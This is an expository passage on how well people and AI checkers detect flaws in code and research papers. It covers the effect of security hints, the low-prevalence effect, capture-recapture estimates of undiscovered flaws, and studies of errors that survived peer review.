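*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a hint can change what people find. The researchers asked 150 people, mostly experienced developers, to review a code change with two planted vulnerabilities. One exposed sensitive information in an error message, and the other used an obsolete method of protecting passwords. Some received no special instructions, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security.

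| Vulnerability | Found with no special instructions | Found when asked to focus on security |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information in an error message | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Obsolete password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Adding a security checklist to the instruction made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the two vulnerabilities. The detection rate for the same people reviewing the same code could be 3% or 46%, depending on what they thought the study was about. Participants in Perry's experiment on AI assistants knew their tasks were security-related, so they may have been more careful than programmers normally are.

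Even people who know that code contains a flaw can still miss it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 participants first reviewed code without being told that the study was about security. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Many who had missed it now found it, but 60 people (41%) still did not.

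### When flaws become rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rarely there, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the visual searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the effect, since radiologists and airport security officers show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

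*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. This reluctance is partly sensible, since the best threshold for reporting a flaw is higher when flaws are rare.

If the effect applies to code and papers, reviewers will miss a larger share of flaws as models make fewer of them. Experiments in which a third or half of the items are flawed would then overstate how well people detect flaws in ordinary work.

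The total number of missed flaws could still fall as flaws become rarer. With Wolfe's figures, a reviewer would miss an average of 3.5 flaws in 100 items if half were flawed, and 0.3 if only one were. But with one flaw per 100 items, the reviewer would have to check about 140 items for every flaw caught, instead of about two. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) therefore argues that more accurate output can take more work to verify. It adds that growing volume can cancel the benefit of accuracy. If an agency receives three times as many applications and better screening halves its error rate, it will approve 50% more harmful ones.

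Adding reviewers may not reduce misses if the rarity of flaws affects them all in the same way. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets and the crowd's combined answer missed even more. A team could avoid this by investigating whenever any one reviewer objects, but it would get more false alarms.

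Nobody seems to have tested the prevalence effect in code review or peer review. In the closest test with written material, Sawyer and Hancock had 30 students look for phishing emails among genuine ones. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) reports that detection was worse when 1% of the emails were malicious than when 5% or 20% were.

The effect could be weaker in code and paper review. Caruso and colleagues found that it was stronger when people learned after each search whether they had been right, and reviewers rarely get feedback that quickly. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. Some classification experiments without feedback found the reverse effect, with people who saw fewer examples of a category starting to include milder cases. Similarly, a reviewer of mostly good code might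 start objecting to trivial points.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Researchers can estimate how many natural flaws remain undiscovered by having two people review the same work independently and comparing their lists. Biologists count animals in a similar way. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many animals in a second catch already have a mark. The formula is:

N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

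Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that the two reviewers found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. If one reviewer finds 6 flaws and the other finds 5, with 2 in common, the estimate is 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15. The second reviewer found a third of the 6 flaws that the first found. If the second reviewer also found a third of all the flaws, their 5 flaws are a third of 15. Together the reviewers found 9 different flaws, so about 6 remain.

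With such short lists, the estimate is very rough. It would be 30 if the reviewers had one flaw in common and 10 if they had three. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a variant called the Chapman estimate, which adds 1 to each count and then subtracts 1 from the result. It gives 13 in this example and still works if the reviewers have no flaws in common.

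The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a paper has 15 flaws, seven of which neither reviewer would ever notice. If each reviewer finds four of the other eight, with two in common, the formula gives an estimate of 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8 flaws instead of 15.

Other problems make the estimate too high. A statistician and a clinician may find few of the same flaws just because they look for different things. False complaints also lengthen reviewers' lists without adding to the overlap. The low overlap between human reviewers in Kim's study could therefore mean that the papers had many undiscovered flaws, or only that the reviewers had different interests.

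Since the 1970s, software engineers have planted defects in programs and used the share that testers find to estimate how many natural defects remain. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces this method to a proposal by Mills. Musa and colleagues objected that planted defects are much easier to find. If testers catch 80% of the planted defects but only 40% of the natural ones, they will think that 20% of the natural defects remain when 60% do. Comparing two people's lists of natural defects avoids this problem.

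Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method using NASA professionals' inspections of software requirements documents. The researchers already knew the documents' defects, including 29 in a specification for a cash machine. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough. With four or more, the best versions typically had errors of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. A journal with two or three reviewers could use it to estimate roughly how much they had missed, but a low estimate would be weak evidence that they had missed little.

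### Errors in published papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) looked for natural flaws in papers that had already passed review. A checker based on GPT-5 read 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal, looking for objective mistakes such as invalid proofs, wrong calculations and numbers that differ between the text and a table. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

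The researchers examined 316 of these flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed that 263 (83%) were real mistakes. They judged 86 of the 263 to be substantive, meaning the mistake could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. They had chosen papers in which the checker had already flagged something substantive, so the share of mistakes that are substantive is probably lower in papers generally.

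Most of the mistakes were minor. One paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But in another, a single invalid step in a probability argument undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker caught 60% of them. If it also catches 60% of natural mistakes, and 83% of its flags are real, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes. But that estimate is right only if natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. If the checker catches only 40% of natural mistakes, the average is nearly ten.

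These figures show that many mistakes survive peer review, but they don't give a detection rate for reviewers, because nobody counted the mistakes that reviewers caught before publication. Reviewers may also have noticed small errors and not mentioned them, and authors may have introduced new ones while revising. At the NeurIPS conference, the average rose from 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Reviewers may have missed more, or the submissions may have contained more to begin with.

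Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, focused on more serious errors. Their collection, SPOT, contains 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers' authors corrected 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32. The researchers included an error only if the papers' authors had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone.

SPOT shows that serious errors can get into the literature, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss them. Some of its papers came from a collection of withdrawn preprints and may never have been peer reviewed. It also excluded flaws that require code or outside data to detect, such as the repeated test data in The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper.

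In 2025, the best model that Son and colleagues tested found 21% of the natural errors in SPOT, while Bianchi's checker caught 60% of planted errors. The models and papers were different, so this gap doesn't show that natural errors are harder to find.

Collections like SPOT may also leave out some types of error. Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 37 involve equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures and 18 inconsistent data. Only two involve missing controls or misreported experimental procedures. Such problems may be rare, or they may be the ones readers are least likely to notice and authors least likely to acknowledge.
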